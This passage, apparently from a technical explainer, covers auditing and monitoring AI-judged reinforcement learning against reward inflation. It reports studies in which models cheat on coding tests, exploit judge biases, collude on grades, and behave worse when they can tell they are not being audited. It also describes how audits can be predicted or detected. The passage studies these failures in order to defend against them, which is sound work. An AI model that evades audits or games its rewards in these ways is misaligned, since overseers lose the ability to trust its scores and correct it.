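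In the running example, graders are right 80% of the time, 80% of summaries are good, and length is unrelated to quality. Suppose the audit uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score with a trusted checker who is always right. Honest grading then scores 0.192 and grading by length scores 0. If judging quality takes effort equivalent to 0.02 points, the plain scheme needs to check 0.02/0.192, or about 10% of grades.

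Now suppose unchecked grades earn the peer score, which pays 0.115 when both graders are honest and 0.5 when both grade by length. Honesty pays the pair better than grading by length only if

0.192*p* + 0.115 × (1 − *p*) − 0.02 ≥ 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

This requires checking about 70% of grades. Getting one grader to stop using length while the other still uses it would require checking 75%. The peer score makes this harder because the audits have to outweigh what the graders gain by colluding.

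Gao and colleagues prove that the plain scheme never needs more checks than a combination with any of the general-purpose peer methods they examined. Their proof assumes that:

- the cheap feature costs nothing to read, looks identical to every grader and says nothing about quality;
- graders either make the full effort or none, and treat every item the same way;
- the designer wants to minimise checks and doesn't care about the total payment;
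- the chance of a check doesn't depend on what graders report.

They leave open whether choosing what to check based on the reports would do better. They also cite their earlier study, in which a simple scheme worked well for peer grading in a large class over three years.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the broader claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In its model, people choose how much effort to make, payments can't be negative, and the goal is to get a given level of effort for the least money. In a simulation with 50 workers, several peer prediction methods motivated effort about as well as checking nearly half the tasks, and simple output agreement did better than checking 60% of them.

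But Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they see, which rules out collusion such as the constant praise that output agreement rewards. Reward is also free for a developer to give, while ground truth is not free to obtain, so the assumptions of Gao and colleagues fit training better. A peer score is still useful if separate evidence shows that the graders have no easily observed feature to coordinate on.

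### What makes an audit hold

In the condition, *p* is the chance that a particular answer is audited. If the policy can tell which answers will be audited, it can inflate its grades on the rest. Suppose audits cover 30% of grades, just enough for a gain of 0.4 and a penalty of 1, but 80% of audited tasks show a sign beforehand that unaudited tasks never show. When the sign is absent, the chance of an audit is 0.06/0.76, or about 8%, and inflating the grade raises the policy's expected reward. If every audited task showed the sign, no audit rate below 100% would deter inflation.

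In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) study this problem for audits that estimate how often a working agent breaks the rules. They simulated an agent that knew which of 500 episodes would be audited. It broke the rules in 79% of episodes, but the audits estimated the rate at 0%.

The effect was much smaller with a real model. Injected text told GPT-4.1-mini to leak a code unless it saw an audit notice, and the model leaked the code about 7.5 percentage points more often when no notice appeared. Zhu and colleagues did not show that a model would exploit such signs without being told to. They also found that an audit with no visible output can still be detected, because it slows down the agent's tools and the delay shows up in the timestamps.

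The safest approach is to choose what to audit after the policy has finished its answer and grade. This is usually easy in training, where the score comes last anyway. But the policy may still be able to predict audits from the prompt. If a developer has answer keys only for maths and audits only maths, the audit rate for all other tasks is zero, and the policy can learn to inflate its grades on them.

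The policy must also be unable to influence the checker. An answer key that neither the policy nor the judge can see, like the one in Zhou's experiments, meets this requirement, but a second model that reads the policy's arguments may not. The average detection rate can also hide a type of error that audits never catch. If audits catch 90% of summaries with a wrong number but never catch a missing fact, *d* is zero for missing facts, and training will favour summaries that leave facts out.

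### What happened when researchers checked only some answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that you can't tell which accepted answers are wrong just from records of what a flawed checker accepted, because the same training logs could occur with different sets of correct answers. Identifying the wrong ones requires outside information, such as audits.

In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B was trained to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The method used the audits to steer each update away from known errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty deters cheating.

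Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested deterrence more directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps against a small reward model, which predicts which answers people or other models would prefer. An audit replaced the small reward model's score with that of two stronger reward models. If the original score was higher by more than a set tolerance, the audit also fined the model being trained for the excess beyond that tolerance. They set the tolerance so that only 10% of the starting model's answers exceeded it. They varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product at 1. Other models then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

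| Audits | Fine | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | none | 68.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, contrary to Becker's simple model. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. At an audit rate of 2%, the most heavily fined answer had a multiplier of −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few answers dominated the updates at the lower rate. Dividing by the standard deviation would have capped these multipliers, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

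They also tried auditing answers when the two small reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. This gave a win rate of 73.1% and cost less than random audits at 20%. But the share of answers audited grew from 5% to about 8% as the policy changed. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold. The policy may have been learning to avoid audits, though the excess could be due to chance. Raising the audit rate gradually with the grade would avoid a threshold.

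Li and colleagues tested audits on models that had already learned to cheat. One was Qwen3-4B, which solved programming problems and could pass by supplying its own test function. At the start, it cheated on about a quarter of its answers. A passing answer received a reward of 3.5, a failing one received 0.5, and a cheating answer caught by an audit received −2.5.

If the honest alternative is a failed answer, cheating gains 3 points when it goes uncaught and loses 3 when caught, so the basic condition requires checking half the passing answers. The researchers checked a third, and random audits failed, as the condition would suggest. By the end of the 40-step runs, 36–56% of answers involved cheating.

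The same budget worked when they instead checked all the passing answers in groups where few had passed, because GRPO rewards those passes most. Auditing these groups first brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps and used roughly half as many checks as random audits. It also worked with a budget of 20% of passing answers, but not with 10%. At 10%, raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 suppressed cheating only temporarily.

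The unbiased correction worked less well on Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat at arithmetic puzzles. With a 28% audit rate, a penalty, and no division by standard deviation, it reduced cheating to below 1%, but accuracy on new problems was 6–12 percentage points lower than with audits of low-pass groups. Auditing every pass gave about the same accuracy as auditing low-pass groups, so the loss came from noise in the correction, not from its expected value.

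In a single run, about 15% of answers were still cheating when caught answers received the same reward as failed ones, with no further penalty. Removing the reward for cheating doesn't necessarily stop it. If all the passing answers in a group are cheating and audits catch them all, every well-formed answer in the group earns the same reward, so the update makes none of them less likely. This is a reason to start audits before inflation appears, or to include a penalty if it already has.

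These experiments used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none audited self-written grades, so the case for auditing them is still mainly theoretical. A cautious starting point would be to audit 20–30% of grades from the first step, with a moderate penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The condition may require a higher rate, especially when the checker misses many inflated grades.

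## Detecting inflation while training runs

Random audits change the reward, so the policy adapts to them. To find out whether the model is inflating its own grades, a designer also needs measurements that never affect training. It's best to plan these before training starts, because a designer who has already seen the results can easily choose a standard that fits them.

### A monitoring routine

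1. Before training, set aside questions with ground truth, drawn at random from the same source as the training questions.
2. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer them. Log the judge's pass rate, the policy's accuracy and the judge's false-positive rate.
3. Have a judge that plays no part in training score the same answers.
4. Read about 20 of the highest-scoring answers next to high-scoring answers from the start of the run.
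5. Decide in advance which results will stop the run.

These checks are still needed on the next run after a clean one. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model's initial tendency to cheat isn't enough to predict when cheating will take hold. The training recipe and chance also matter.

The fourth step compares early and late answers because an exploit can look harmless in a single answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded habit already appeared in good answers. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed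 three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found all six, and its estimates of when they started were off by 20 steps on average.

### A worked run

The numbers in this table are invented. The policy answers 1,000 held-out questions every 50 steps, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers throughout.

| Step | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Judge–truth gap | Outside judge's pass rate |
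| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10 points | 45% |
| 50 | 57% | 48% | 21% | 9 points | 51% |
| 100 | 64% | 54% | 27% | 10 points | 56% |
| 150 | 70% | 58% | 35% | 12 points | 60% |
| 200 | 74% | 58% | 45% | 16 points | 61% |
| 300 | 82% | 58% | 65% | 24 points | 63% |
| 400 | 89% | 58% | 80% | 31 points | 65% |

The judge's pass rate climbs for all 400 steps and gives no warning of inflation. The false-positive rate rises first, reaching 27% at step 100, when the judge–truth gap is still at its starting value. The gap lags because it depends on both the false-positive rate and the share of answers that are wrong, which has fallen from 60% to 46%. Accuracy stops rising after step 150, but the designer can't be sure of that at step 200 because one flat checkpoint could be chance.

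Real runs may not follow this order. If the judge accepts most wrong answers from the start, the false-positive rate has little room to rise, and stalled accuracy may be the first sign.

Suppose the designer decided to stop the run if the false-positive rate was at least 10 points above its starting value at two checks in a row. The rate is 15 points above at step 150 and 25 above at step 200, so the designer stops the run at step 200 and goes back to the step-150 checkpoint. Requiring two checks prevents many false alarms. If each of eight checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, stopping at the first alarm would end about a third of healthy runs, while waiting for two in a row would end fewer than 2%.

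### How many answers to check

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the rise in the false-positive rate at step 100 is about 5 points, so a 7-point rise stands out. With 300 questions, the margin is about 9 points, and the designer wouldn't see a clear rise until step 150.

If a judge rejects all of 300 randomly chosen wrong answers, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. A judge with a true rate of 1% would reject all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single false acceptance raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. If the policy is right 90% of the time, finding 300 wrong answers takes about 3,000 questions.

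The bound applies only to the checkpoint that produced the answers. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the held-out set also makes that checkpoint's accuracy look slightly too high, so the final estimate needs fresh questions.

### When a second judge disagrees

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they scored its answers to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost at least 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

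The way the two curves move is much better evidence of inflation than the distance between them. A judge that is always 30 points too generous creates a wide gap without any inflation, but a fixed bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. The comparison can still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy's style changes.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (presented at ICML 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked more closely at what such a policy learns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b) in others. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models scored answers to 300 held-out questions against the same rubrics.

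Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

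The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with news summaries:

- The answer met only part of the criterion. The rubric asks for the date and cause of a fire, and the summary gives only the date.
- The judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. The rubric asks the summary to say that the mayor resigned, and the summary says only that the city will hold an election.
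- The answer matched the topic but missed the specific point. The rubric asks for the size of a tax cut, and the summary mentions taxes.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, so they are worth looking for in high-scoring answers whichever judge the run uses.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no second judge. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same words without seeing the rubric:

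gap = average log-probability per word without the rubric − average log-probability per word with it

If the averages are −1.4 and −0.9, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four main runs, this gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, while the training score was highest at or near the end. The gap looks like a useful signal for when to stop training, though each configuration had only one training run. Because the gap measures progress towards the rubric, it can't reveal a problem that the rubric leaves out.

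The rubrics in this study missed some aspects of answer quality. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared answers without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

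About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is the cause, but their evidence is correlational. A designer who trains on rubrics should therefore also compare some answers from the model in training with the starting model's, without using the rubric.

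The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with each other, but they could still share blind spots with the training judge.

### When the judge itself changes

Scores can also move because a provider has changed the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with human marks, but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, so correlation doesn't show how strict a judge is.

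The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judge models, and the average score shifted every time. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, which would make an unchanged policy appear to have declined steeply. One provider withdrew a judge partway through the study.

A designer should keep the judge on one version where possible and have it rescore a saved set of answers at every checkpoint. If the scores on those answers move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 saved essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but didn't correct the judge's bias.

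### Computing the verdict from findings

A judge can also find a serious fault and still give a good mark. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 23 structured research records with five planted errors in each. In 17 of them, the auditor rounded its overall mark up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold.

One planted error was a claim recommending an approach that the record listed as a failure. In 22 cases, the auditor flagged this error as critical but scored the relevant category 3 or 4 out of 5, when its instructions called for 1 or 2.

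Liu and colleagues conclude that the model should list findings and a fixed rule should turn them into a verdict. For summaries, the rule might reject any answer with one critical finding or two major ones. If the model lists an invented quotation as critical, it then can't pass the summary. But it can still omit the quotation from its findings or call it minor, so the designer should track the number and severity of findings during the run. Liu and colleagues base their case for a computed verdict on the auditor's failures and haven't yet tested one.

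The auditor caught 95 of the 115 planted errors. It did worst on experiments linked to a claim that didn't exist, finding only 5 of 23. A short program that checks the links could find all 23.

### Mechanical checks around the judge

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that fixed checks like this should be able to overrule an AI judge. The evidence comes from systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. These systems change prompts instead of weights, but they create similar opportunities for inflation.

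In one case, agents found saved answer keys and scored 100% on a set of contract questions. The same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. In another case, the rewriting model added phrases that the judge rewarded, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects.

In a third failure, a broken prompt produced output that the scoring script could not parse. The script filled in a default mark of 3, which happened to lower the measured error. Training code should reject judgments it cannot parse and log how often they occur.

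Over about 50 rounds of prompt rewriting, the fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed an AI reviewer and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count doesn't show how much the checks improved the final prompts.

Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%, after four rounds of rewriting its rubric had not helped. However, a model had produced most of those reference scores, and Wahi tested only one model family, mostly on small sets of questions. Splitting the judge into four roles that argue over the evidence is still only a proposal.

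One check that is easy to add to a training run is a *canary case*, a question that no honest answer can pass, such as one whose answer key is deliberately wrong. If the policy passes it, the designer should look for leaked answers before trusting any other score.

### When there is no ground truth

Without ground truth, the designer can't calculate accuracy or the overall false-positive rate. The best remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of answers at a few checkpoints. If that isn't possible, the designer can still compare judges. In the worked run, the gap between the two judges' pass rates grows from 5 points at the start to 10 at step 150 and 24 at step 400. The growing gap is a clear warning, but the designer can't tell from it that accuracy has stopped improving, because the outside judge's pass rate also rises by 5 points after step 150.

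Designers can fill part of the gap by planting errors in good summaries, such as a changed number or an invented quotation, and counting how many of the altered summaries the judge accepts. They should plant the errors in fresh summaries from each checkpoint, because a frozen judge will give about the same results on an old set throughout the run, even while the policy is learning a style that hides mistakes.

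This test covers only errors the designer thought of, and the policy may find others. Outside judges can also share the training judge's weaknesses, as in Zhou's experiment. One judge's score falling while the other's rises is good evidence of inflation, but if both rise, the answers may be improving or both judges may be overrating them.
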